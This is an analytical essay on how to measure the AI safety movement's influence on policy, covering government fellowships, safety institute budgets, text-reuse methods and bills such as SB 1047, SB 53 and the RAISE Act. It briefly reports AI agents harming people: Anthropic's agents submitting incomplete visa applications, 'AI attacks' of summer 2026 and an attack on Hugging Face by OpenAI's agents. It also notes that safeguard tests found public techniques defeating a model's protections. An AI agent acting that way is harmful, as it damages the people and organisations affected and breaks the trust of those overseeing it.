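Fellows should be counted separately because an outside organisation pays them and the host office commits to very little. The best-known dispute concerns the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places people with technical knowledge in government. In October 2023, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows through Horizon. They worked in congressional offices, at think tanks and in agencies including the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Critics feared the fellows would draw Congress's attention towards long-term risks and away from rules on present harms.

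Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied that they were directing policy. They said that Horizon takes no position on legislation and that fellows answer to the offices that host them. This reasonably answers the charge of giving orders, but it does not address selection, because a funder that chooses people who already worry about catastrophe does not need to instruct them.

Bordelon had little evidence tying fellows to particular texts. He cited an Open Philanthropy web page that listed drafting legislation among the work fellows would do, and photographs of at least two Horizon fellows at the first Senate Insight Forum. Neither shows that a fellow wrote a specific provision that the office would otherwise have left out.

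In December 2023, Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank with large grants from Open Philanthropy, had helped shape Biden's executive order on AI. This linked RAND to a specific policy document more firmly than the evidence about Horizon does. But the report concerned RAND's own researchers, so it does not show that Horizon influenced such a document.

Technology companies as well as safety funders paid for congressional staff. Politico also found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. A count of fellows should therefore record who pays for each one.

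Offices that host AI fellows, like lawmakers who accept briefings, are probably already interested in AI. A fair comparison group would be offices that wanted a particular Horizon fellow who went to another office. If the two groups had similar records on AI beforehand and only the hosts later proposed rules on catastrophic risk, the fellows would be a plausible cause.

### What a tie to an official is worth

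*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, studied the value of personal ties using lobbyists who had worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by an average of 24%. Their expertise had not changed, so clients had evidently been paying partly for the connection.

Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi (2014) directly compared the two explanations, connections and expertise, in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* They found that when politicians change committees, lobbyists who know them tend to follow them to new subjects. Some specialists also had access to politicians of both parties, which suggests that expertise matters too, but connections brought a more consistent financial reward.

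These results show what clients will pay for access, not how much policy the access buys. They also concern people who left government to lobby, whereas Christiano, Leung and Irving moved the other way. Still, the same method could work for AI policy. Suppose organisations with close ties to a departing adviser had 12 White House meetings in the year before he left and seven in the year after, while similar organisations without such ties went from ten to nine. Then:

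value of the tie = (12 − 7) − (10 − 9) = 4 meetings a year

Sacks's departure in 2026 could provide such a test, but the loss of access might be small. His colleague Sriram Krishnan also left, at the end of June. Axios describes Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as continuing their work, including the push for preemption. Baasch had worked with both men, so their allies may still have access.

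Officials may also favour a future employer. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Kelly's move to Anthropic raises the question of whether Kelly favoured the company while in government, but one of the few public checks shows no sign of this. In November 2024, under Kelly, the US institute and its British counterpart published tests of an Anthropic model, and the US institute reported that publicly known techniques had defeated the model's built-in safeguards in most cases.

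### Testing one post

An appointee can affect policy only where the post leaves room for choice. The head of the US institute cannot license a model or block its release, and companies submit models for testing voluntarily. The head seems to have more say over what to test and what to publish.

The institute's choice of tests did change. Its reports of late 2024 on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. The software and AI development tests bear on whether AI could automate AI research, a central worry in Christiano's field. CAISI's September 2025 report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek covered performance, cost, security, and whether the company's models repeated Chinese government narratives.

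The departure of Kelly's team does not explain the whole difference. Lutnick had also given CAISI a new mission, and DeepSeek's models were already public, whereas the 2024 reports assessed American models before release. The British institute helped run those earlier tests, so Christiano did not choose their subjects alone. Isolating his contribution would require the American institute's test plans from before and after he joined in April 2024.

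The director appears not to have controlled whether the centre published its findings. On 26 June 2026, while Fall was in charge, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had been "directed to cease the publication of its findings". Publication had not resumed by November under Raman, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials also said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the reports of an order are right, replacing Fall with a researcher like Burns would have restored publication only if the new director could get the order lifted.

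The post of AI czar carries even less formal power. Sacks's job was to advise, and Clayton's Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI. But the two men have taken different positions. Sacks worked for preemption. Clayton said in October that the force was considering mandatory incident reports from AI developers, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). He also said the government had told Anthropic to help organisations affected by its agents, after the agents submitted incomplete visa applications on a State Department website.

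Clayton has no background in the technology industry (AFP, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026), and he wants America to reach superintelligence first. An indicator based on appointees' ties would therefore not count his appointment as a gain for the safety movement, even though mandatory reporting is closer to the movement's demands than anything Sacks offered in office. Clayton may not be responsible for the change, since Sacks left before the AI attacks of summer 2026 and might have responded to them in the same way.

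Clayton's influence may soon be harder to separate from that of his other offices. In November the White House said he would also fill in as national cyber director until the Senate confirms Kirsten Davies (Matishak, 2026, *'Overwhelming' support leads Trump to lock in Davies for national cyber czar*). The force's recommendations are due around the start of February 2027. If they include mandatory reporting, evaluators could look for White House plans for it that predate 4 October, the day Trump announced Clayton's appointment.

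## Budgets of government AI safety institutes

A director who worries about catastrophic risk can do little about it without staff and computing power, and governments publish what they plan to spend on both. Budgets are easy to quantify but can mislead, because a government can announce the same money several times, and an institute's budget can grow while its work on catastrophic risk shrinks.

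### From a request to a payment

In the United States, public money passes through five stages. The examples are about CAISI, the US institute, and its parent agency, NIST. Years are US fiscal years, so 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026.

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | The president asks Congress for an amount | $27 million for CAISI in 2027 |
| Authorised | A law permits a programme and may limit its funding | $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, in a bill that a House committee approved in June 2026 |
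| Appropriated | Congress gives an agency legal power to commit money | Up to $10 million for CAISI in 2026 |
| Obligated | The agency commits money by hiring staff or signing contracts | $38.2 million for all of NIST's AI work in 2025 |
| Spent | The Treasury pays the salaries and invoices | Payments in 2027 on a contract signed in 2026 |

A comparison with CAISI's budget can change almost threefold depending on which stage of the US budget process it uses. The British institute's planned budget for 2026/27 is £60 million, or $78 million at $1.30 to the pound. That is nearly eight times CAISI's latest appropriation, about four times the annual sum in the bill and less than three times the president's request. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's. Dividing £60 million by CAISI's $10 million appropriation gives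 six if the currencies are not converted, so Transformer either skipped the conversion or used other figures.

Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes the 2026 law's accompanying statement, which set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for CAISI. Because "up to" sets only a maximum, NIST could have given CAISI less than $10 million and still followed the instruction.

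Agencies do not always commit money in the year they receive it. According to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the agency had $51.0 million for AI in 2025 but obligated only $38.2 million. For 2026 it had $56.0 million and expected to obligate $70.0 million, presumably by using the previous year's leftover funds. NIST's AI budget therefore grew by 10% measured by appropriations and by 83% measured by obligations, but only the increase in appropriations reflects a decision by Congress to spend more.

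NIST's own figures for the 2027 request also differ. The budget submission adds $16 million to CAISI's existing $11 million, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $28 million, apparently because it adds the whole $17 million increase for AI at NIST, although almost $1 million of that covers inflation across all the agency's AI programmes.

### The British and American series

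The table pairs each US fiscal year with the British financial year that began six months earlier. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Financial year | UK institute | UK institute in 2025/26 prices | US institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | £100 million start-up sum | — | Up to $10 million appropriated |
| 2024/25 | — | — | $10 million appropriated |
| 2025/26 | £66 million planned | £66.0 million | Up to $10 million appropriated |
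| 2026/27 | £60 million planned | £58.8 million | $27 million requested |
| 2027/28 | £60 million planned | £57.7 million | — |
| 2028/29 | £60 million planned | £56.5 million | — |
| 2029/30 | £60 million planned | £55.4 million | — |

The British government announced the £100 million for its taskforce in April 2023 as initial funding, without an annual breakdown, so the difference between that sum and the later £66 million does not show that funding was cut by a third. The later figures come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the institute is part of. DSIT (2025) cautions that they are a guide and may not match its final spending, because it intends to move money between years and programmes.

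The institute's annual budget fell 9%, from £66 million to £60 million, after an announcement that sounded like new money. In June 2025 the government said the institute would get £240 million, which is £60 million a year for four years. DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, published in October, included the same £240 million, so adding the two announcements together would count it twice. In its own plans, DSIT describes the money as enough to "maintain current operations".

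Inflation makes the cut larger. The third column uses the formula:

real value = cash value ÷ (1 + annual inflation)^(years since 2025/26)

If prices rise by 2% a year, the Bank of England's target, the institute's budget in 2029/30 will buy 16% less than its budget in 2025/26 did. With inflation of 3%, it would buy 19% less. DSIT expects its total research budget to grow in real terms over the same period, so the institute is due to receive a smaller share of it.

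FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI's appropriation has stayed the same for three years. This does not reflect three separate decisions, because Congress funded 2025 through a continuing resolution, which largely repeats the previous year's budget. Congress had not passed a regular 2027 budget for NIST by November 2026 either, so the $27 million is still only a request. Another continuing resolution runs until 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

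Canada's 2024 budget promised C$50 million over five years for a Canadian AI Safety Institute, an average of C$10 million a year. The institute shares the initials CAISI with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so a keyword search can easily return results for both. The budget of the EU's AI Office is hard to compare with either one's. The office is part of the European Commission and also enforces the AI Act, so its budget would include legal and supervisory work that the other institutes do not do.

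Staff numbers would avoid problems with currencies and inflation, but governments do not publish them on the same basis. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff. NIST gives numbers for all its AI work, which had 81 posts in 2025 and 93 in 2026, and would have 127 in 2027 if Congress approved the request. Counting posts also overstates the workforce, since NIST's 81 posts in 2025 were equivalent to only 67 full-time employees.

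### What the money buys

NIST would spend about $11 million of the $16 million increase requested for CAISI on rapid tests of American and foreign models, covering their capabilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and for publishing evaluations. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) calls the $11 million for testing a "base", but it is separate from the $11 million that CAISI already has.

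Pay and benefits for 34 new posts would take up about a third of the increase. Research contracts would take $3.0 million, equipment $1.8 million and grants $0.8 million. The new posts include five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists, two specialists in offensive cyber operations and one standards architect. Salaries for all 34 would cost $3.7 million in the first year, because NIST expects the posts to be empty for a quarter of it, and $4.9 million in a full year. If Congress then kept CAISI's budget flat, the centre would have less to spend on everything else.

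NIST proposed to judge the results of the funding increase by the number of testing reports CAISI publishes. It expected eight reports in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029 with the increase, and four in 2027 and five a year from 2029 without it. But if the reported order to stop publishing remains in force, CAISI will publish no reports regardless of its funding.

The British institute also funds outside research. In March 2025 it opened a Challenge Fund to researchers and non-profits anywhere in the world (DSIT, 2025). Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* puts the fund at £5 million, with grants of up to £200,000, so it could pay for 25 projects or more. If some recipients belong to the AI safety movement, the institute's budget is a source of income for the movement as well as a possible sign of its influence.

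An institute's budget can also be a poor guide to its authority. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their recent models list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI seems to have tested one of two Anthropic models days before the Trump administration restricted exports of both, but its findings apparently had little effect on the decision. A larger budget might have improved the tests without giving officials any more reason to act on them.

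### New names and changed mandates

Researchers should mark the 2025 renamings of both institutes as breaks in the series. When the British institute changed its name in February, the government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This probably brought the institute closer to AI safety advocates' concerns, even though its name no longer includes "safety".

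The American change in June is harder to classify. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that officials described it as a shift towards innovation and standards. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who sponsored the House bill on CAISI, thought the institute had "many of the same functions" before and after the change. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a committee in January 2026 that the centre should focus on standards. In July he told the same committee that it needed more resources to recruit people for testing and evaluation.

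The 2027 request mixes these purposes. It covers cyber, chemical and biological threats, which can be catastrophic, but also analysis of Chinese models and the promotion of AI that "protects free speech and American values". NIST does not say how much of the $11 million for rapid testing would go to each threat. Depending on how strict they are, coders might therefore count anywhere from very little of the increase to all $11 million as work on catastrophic risk.

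A simple calculation shows why the total can mislead:

spending on catastrophic risk = total budget × share devoted to catastrophic risk

Suppose an institute spends 60% of its $10 million budget, or $6 million, on catastrophic risk. Its budget then rises to $27 million, but a new mandate cuts the share for catastrophic risk to 20%. It now spends $5.4 million on catastrophic risk, 10% less than before, although its budget has almost tripled.

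New duties can reduce the share even if nobody decides to cut it. A Senate bill to put CAISI into law would also require NIST to produce cybersecurity toolkits and standards for detecting and labelling AI-generated content, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. If Congress added those duties without providing more money, NIST would have to take staff from other work.

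### Who asked for the money

AI safety groups have lobbied openly for NIST's budget. On 21 April 2026, 26 organisations sent the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee a letter, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is the first signatory listed, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the AI Policy Network also signed. But so did the software company Workday, a software trade association and two universities. The letter is mostly about innovation and competitiveness, and does not mention extinction or loss of control.

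The signatories asked Congress to raise both the $55 million for NIST's AI work and CAISI's $10 million, but they did not name a sum, so nobody can calculate what share of their request Congress grants. They could claim success if CAISI's appropriation rose to $11 million, though Obernolte has said the centre will need about $100 million a year.

The letter also came too late to have caused the president's request for $27 million. In Gates and Szakal's timeline, NIST sends its 2028 request to the Commerce Department, and the department passes it to the White House, more than a year before the fiscal year starts. On the same calendar, the 2027 request would have reached the White House by autumn 2025. ARI says it led a similar letter a year earlier, and that one could have had some effect on the request. To test this, researchers would need to know how much NIST first asked the department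 for, and whether anyone raised the figure after the earlier letter arrived.

Advocates can claim less credit for Congress's 2026 budget for NIST than the total increase suggests. In a statement, ARI welcomed "a major increase" for the agency. NIST's total rose by $690 million, but $663 million of this was for individual projects chosen by Congress, according to Gates and Szakal. NIST's laboratory budget fell by $13 million. Its AI work gained $5 million, and CAISI's appropriation did not change.

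Advocates may still have helped to prevent a cut. The administration had wanted to cut $325 million from NIST's budget, and a House panel chose to raise it instead, as MeriTalk reported. But Congress protected many NIST programmes unrelated to AI, so CAISI might have kept its $10 million without any letter.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee unanimously backed a version of the House bill with $20 million a year, but put off a decision on changing that amount. Obernolte had proposed raising it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because he could not yet say exactly what CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the increase. A House Science Committee (2026) draft of the bill also provides for a study to recommend a funding level.

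Obernolte has since cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as proof that CAISI's work is urgent. The attack took place in July, so it cannot explain the amendment he proposed in June.

At least three other explanations fit the growing support for CAISI:

- **National security.** NIST justifies the increase partly by cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats and Chinese models. Officials responsible for defence could want such tests even if no AI safety group existed.
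- **Industry demand.** Developers and their customers can use a federal tester's results as evidence that a product is reliable. Workday and the trade association signed the same letter as the safety groups, so the letter cannot separate the two interests.
- **The government's own priorities.** The request for 2027 would cut NIST's total by more than half, or by 28% if one-off projects are left out, while raising its AI budget by $17 million. Quantum research would lose $28 million and biotechnology $19 million. An administration that wants American dominance in AI could have made these choices without any help from advocates.

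In Britain, too, ministers may have kept funding the institute because they expected its work to make people more willing to use AI. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the institute's £240 million was part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme to increase the use of AI across the economy.

A specific instruction from Congress would distinguish between these explanations better than a larger total would. In the April letter, advocates asked for money for interpretability (research into how AI models work internally), and NIST did not mention interpretability when it justified CAISI's increase. If the final 2027 law set aside money for it, the advocates would have a stronger claim to influence than if CAISI received only the $27 million the president had already requested. Even then, researchers would have to check whether the universities or companies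 that signed the letter had separately asked for it.

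## Tracing bill text to advocates

A clause in a law can be better evidence of influence than an advocacy group's total budget, because researchers can compare the clause with what advocates had already written. A match can show where the wording came from, but not that the legislature would have decided differently without the advocates, who may have drafted what the bill's author already wanted.

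### Sponsors, drafts and interviews

In most American legislatures, a bill's sponsor is the member who introduces it. California calls that member the author and uses "sponsor" for an outside organisation that promotes the bill and has often proposed or helped to draft it. Committees name these organisations in their analyses, so researchers can look up which groups worked on a bill.

Three groups sponsored SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, and Economic Security Action California, which campaigns on economic policy. The Secure AI Project, a small non-profit, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor of SB 53, Wiener's narrower 2025 bill, and the other two groups sponsored both bills. Under the narrow definition of the movement, two of the three sponsors of each bill were therefore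 AI safety groups.

Formal sponsorship is strong evidence that a group was involved, but it does not show who wrote which clause. Wiener had already published an outline of his plans, SB 294, in September 2023. The sponsors may have shaped the bill from the start if they helped with that outline, but if they joined later, they may have mainly organised support.

Internal documents can establish who wrote a bill. In March 2017 the office of Robin Vos, speaker of the Wisconsin Assembly, sent the legislature's legal staff a model bill (a template for legislators to adapt) on campus speech and asked that it be "drafted as stated". The Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank, had written the model bill. The Center for Public Integrity reported the request in 2019 as part of an investigation with USA Today and the Arizona Republic.

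The same investigation shows why interviews alone are unreliable. Reporters spoke to more than 50 legislators who had sponsored copied bills. Half knew they had used a model bill. Twenty said they did not know their bill's source or claimed to have written at least part of it, and five insisted the bill was their own work, although several passages matched a model bill almost word for word. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania legislator, was stunned to learn that he had put his name to 72 copied bills.

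A bill's original sponsor may also not be responsible for its final text, because legislators can replace a bill's contents. LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* gives the example of the Affordable Care Act, the US health-insurance law of 2010, which began as a seven-page bill on mortgage help for service personnel and ended up 900 pages long. Crediting its original sponsor with health reform would therefore be a mistake. To trace such changes, researchers need dated copies of every version of a bill. If a clause changes soon after a group asked for exactly that change, the request is a plausible cause.

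### Comparing two texts

To compare a draft with a bill, researchers first clean both texts by removing line numbers, page headers and punctuation. They then split each text into overlapping sequences of words. For example, "a developer shall report each safety incident" contains three five-word sequences, which start at "a", "developer" and "shall". Next they remove boilerplate, the stock legal phrases found in most bills, and count the distinct sequences that appear in both texts. Finally, they check which text came first, because a match alone doesn't show which text was the source.

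Suppose an advocacy group's draft has 40 distinct sequences and a bill has 50, and they share 15. Together they contain 40 + 50 − 15 = 75 distinct sequences.

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How similar are the two texts overall? | 15 ÷ 75 | 0.20 |
| How much of the draft survives in the bill? | 15 ÷ 40 | 37.5% |
| How much of the bill matches the draft? | 15 ÷ 50 | 30% |

The overall score of 0.20, called Jaccard similarity, is useful for finding near-copies among thousands of bills, but it falls when one text is much longer than the other. If the legislature moved the same 15 sequences into a bill with 500, Jaccard similarity would drop to 15 ÷ 525, or about 0.03, even though 37.5% of the draft would still survive. The survival figure is therefore the better guide to what happened to an advocate's proposal. The 30% figure shows how much of the bill might have come from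 the group, which matters if the group claims to have written it.

Boilerplate inflates all three figures. If five of the 15 shared sequences were stock phrases, removing them from both texts would cut the surviving share to 10 ÷ 35, or about 29%. Standard definitions cause a similar problem. The National Press Foundation's *How to Report on “Copycat Legislation,” from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* notes that most opioid bills contain one for opioids. Two AI bills could match because both copied a definition of AI from an existing law.

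Exact sequences also miss small edits. If a legislator changes "shall" to "must" in the sentence about safety incidents, all three sequences stop matching, although the meaning is the same. Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, used a more forgiving method that biologists developed to compare genetic sequences. It looks for the best-matching stretch of two texts, adding points for matching words and deducting points for mismatches and gaps. To reduce the effect of boilerplate, they adjusted each score:

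adjusted score = raw score × (1 − average similarity to 1,000 randomly chosen matches)

A match with a raw score of 200 and an average similarity of 0.7 would keep only 60 points, because its wording is common. With an average similarity of 0.1, it would keep 180.

Linder and colleagues applied the method to about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. They tested it on 1,000 bills that the National Conference of State Legislatures had grouped by topic. Pairs that scored above 100 usually came from the same group, but nearly all same-group pairs scored lower. A high score is therefore good evidence that two bills cover similar policy, but a low score is almost no evidence that they are unrelated. Because the test used shared topics, it does not show how well the method detects copying from an advocate.

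### Studies of copied legislation

Most of the evidence on copied state laws concerns the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings companies and mostly Republican state legislators together to write model bills. Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business’s “Model Bills”?*, counted 231 state laws based on ALEC's models in 1995, using ALEC's internal list rather than a comparison of texts. The count therefore measures influence that ALEC attributed to itself, and ALEC promoted its legislative record to the companies that funded it.

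Hertel-Fernandez's statistical model predicts about 14 ALEC laws in a state whose legislators spent the least time on policy, and about two where they spent the most. He concludes that model bills succeed where legislators lack the time and staff to write their own, especially if they already favour business.

The number of ALEC bills introduced in a state was a poor guide to how many were enacted. In 1995, Illinois, California and New York were among the states with the most introductions, at 52, 41 and 37. Illinois enacted 11 of its bills, while California and New York enacted few. An AI safety group that counted only introductions could similarly misjudge its strength in large states.

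*Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* compared nearly 1,000 leaked model bills from a business lobbying group with all state legislation from 1995 to 2013. It estimates that legislators based 10,370 introduced bills and 1,573 laws on these models, or about 0.8% of all bills and 0.7% of all laws. Bills based on the models were therefore no more likely to pass than others. The Center for Public Integrity's investigation covered models from many more groups and found at least 10,000 near-copies introduced in eight years, of which more than 2,100 became law.

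Another approach is to look for signs of lobbying in a bill's text without comparing it with a draft. In *Which bills are lobbied?*, Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma (2020) trained software on more than 100,000 federal bills, about half of which had recorded lobbying. The software distinguished lobbied bills from the rest with 78% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to about 88% when the lobbied group included only bills lobbied at least 50 times.

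The software does not identify who lobbied or what they changed. Slobozhan and colleagues assume that lobbying alters a bill's text, but lobbyists also choose which bills to work on. A bill about patents or health insurance will attract them even if they never change a word. Some of the most useful clues were the names of members of Congress, which probably reflect whose bills attract lobbyists. The software gave the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019 a 99% chance of having been lobbied, although the data contained no record of lobbying on it. The lobbying may have gone unreported, or the bill may have resembled others that companies care about.

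### Text comparison of AI bills

The largest comparison of AI bills with outside drafts, *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), compared 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between January 2023 and April 2025 with three model bills. One model bill reportedly came from Workday, a company that makes software for managing staff. The others came from ALEC and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The paper classed an introduced bill as highly similar to a model bill if at least ten of the model bill's sentences closely matched text in the introduced bill.

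Twelve bills were highly similar to the Lawyers' Committee's model, nine to Workday's and four to ALEC's. That is at most 25 bills, or 1.4% of the total. The closest match was the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which followed the Lawyers' Committee's model almost sentence by sentence but left out its section on data security.

The number of bills resembling Workday's model fell from five in 2024 to one in the first months of 2025. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition may have contributed to the decline. If so, a group can lose influence when its authorship becomes known, which gives it a reason to conceal where a draft came from.

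None of the three models came from an AI safety group, so the study cannot show how much influence such groups had. Pham and colleagues analysed only the latest version of each bill, so they would have missed any clause that an advocate supplied and a committee later deleted. The American Civil Liberties Union, which co-published the study, had endorsed the AI Civil Rights Act, but readers can check the matching sentences.

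*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, an April 2026 conference presentation on more than 600 state AI bills, also reports that copying across state lines is rare and mostly limited to definitions, while repetition within a state is common. *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* likewise finds that legislators reintroduce bills in later sessions and submit duplicates in the same session. Any study of SB 53 would therefore have to compare it with SB 1047 first, since Wiener could have reused his own text without new help from the sponsors.

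School guidance on AI is a clearer case of copying, though it is not legislation. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) found text from a template by TeachAI, an initiative on AI in schools, in the guidance of West Virginia and Utah. It counted shared sequences of five, eight and ten words. Its chart of matches does not show who copied whom, but the template's purpose and the release dates would help establish this.

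### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 changed substantially before it reached the governor. The original bill would have created a state division to oversee frontier models and required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. It would also have let the attorney general sue a developer for breaking the rules even if no disaster had occurred. In August 2024 the Assembly's appropriations committee removed the division and the perjury penalty and restricted lawsuits filed before any harm had occurred.

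In a July letter, Anthropic had asked legislators to remove the division and limit such lawsuits. Wiener acknowledged that the amendments drew on the company's suggestions. This is more direct evidence of influence than the sponsors' names because it links a dated request to specific changes. But other critics had raised similar objections, so the committee might have weakened the bill without Anthropic.

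The legislature passed the amended bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He signed SB 53 exactly a year later. The table compares the final versions of both bills with New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act after its late changes.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE Act after late changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety protocols | A written protocol, including the ability to shut a model down; no release if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A published safety framework that the developer must follow | A published framework similar to California's |
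| Incident reporting | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | To the state within 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, including some contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees whose work involves serious safety risks | None |
| Liability or audits | A duty of reasonable care; annual independent audits | Fines of up to $1 million per violation; no audits | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations; no audits |

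Three of the four provisions survived from SB 1047 to SB 53 in some form. The duty to take care and the audits did not. In the summer of 2025, SB 53 included audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed them in September. SB 1047 would have let a court ask whether a developer had done enough to prevent a disaster, whereas under SB 53 the state mainly checks whether a developer has published its plans, reported incidents and kept its promises.

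SB 53 gave the sponsors more than existing law, which required none of this, but less than SB 1047 would have. A text comparison could misstate both the gain and the shortfall. SB 53 calls for a "frontier AI framework" where SB 1047 had a "safety and security protocol", so exact matching would miss some of what carried over. A text comparison could also treat the whistleblower provisions as closely related without showing that SB 53 protects fewer people.

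The sponsors and a group of expert advisers are both possible sources of SB 53's provisions. Newsom appointed the group to advise on frontier AI after he vetoed SB 1047. Its June 2025 report favoured more transparency, a system for reporting incidents, whistleblower protection and independent checks. Until July, SB 53 had dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing project. Wiener then expanded it and said he was following the report. One of the experts, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047, so the group was not simply repeating the views of that bill's sponsors.

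However, Newsom might never have appointed the experts if the sponsors had not got SB 1047 through the legislature, so the sponsors could have influenced SB 53 through a bill that failed. To separate this effect from their direct help with SB 53, researchers would need the sponsors' dated proposals for the expanded bill and earlier drafts of the experts' report. A clause that appears in a sponsor's proposal before it appears in the report would be good evidence that the clause came from the sponsor.

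The AI companies were another source. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before California required them to, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, concludes that the strictest versions failed while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. SB 53's publication requirement may therefore have changed little at the leading companies at first, but it could matter later because a company can abandon a voluntary framework more easily than a legal duty.

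### New York and Illinois

New York has no equivalent to California's formal outside sponsors, so researchers must identify the groups behind the RAISE Act from lobbying records, statements and interviews. Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes carried the bill. Early versions included independent audits and whistleblower protection, but the legislature passed it in June 2025 without either provision.

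The bill that passed would still have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to further changes. These removed the bar on release and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. They also replaced much of the bill's language with wording based on SB 53, but kept New York's 72-hour deadline and created an office to oversee developers.

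This late rewrite could badly mislead a study of text reuse. Encode had sponsored SB 53, so a researcher who used that California law to represent advocates' demands would find more of their text in the RAISE Act after the changes, even though the changes removed the New York bill's strongest duty. The added text is better evidence of Hochul's influence and of pressure for uniform rules than of the safety groups' success.

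Researchers could also miss the rewrite because New York made the agreed changes through another bill. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the RAISE Act as A 6453B and S 6953B, and separately lists A 9449 and S 8828, whose title does not mention the RAISE Act. Researchers who collected only the original bills would be analyzing a stricter law than the one developers must obey.

Illinois then enacted the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that no other US jurisdiction requires independent audits of AI developers' safety practices. It describes the law as the third in an apparently coordinated set, presumably with California's and New York's.

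Coordination could mean that safety groups took the same proposals to all three states, that legislators talked to one another, or that companies wanted similar rules everywhere. Researchers can use the bills' audit provisions to help tell these explanations apart. If SB 315 used distinctive audit language from SB 1047 or an early version of the RAISE Act, researchers could ask who brought it to Illinois. A match with a company's proposal or an established auditing standard would suggest that the language came from there instead.

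### A ban that is only a proposal

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a proposed ban on superintelligence that is far closer to what MIRI and ControlAI want than any of the state laws are. It would prohibit AI systems that surpass human intelligence or could overthrow governments, and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules in place. Companies that broke the ban would face dissolution, and individuals up to 20 years in prison.

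Announcing or introducing such a bill shows that at least one member is willing to sponsor it, but doesn't show that it can pass. The bill had not become law by November, and any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 must be reintroduced in the new Congress. Common Dreams reported that Casar had joined Sanders in introducing the ban, but a week later it quoted Sanders as saying he would "soon be introducing" it. Researchers should therefore record the date each chamber received the bill, not the date of the press conference.

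ControlAI had shared a draft ban with congressional offices, so comparing that draft with the bill could help test the group's role in the proposal. If much of the draft's distinctive wording appears in the bill, ControlAI probably helped write it. The group would still have had no influence on federal law unless the bill changed a later decision, for example by making a milder proposal easier to pass.

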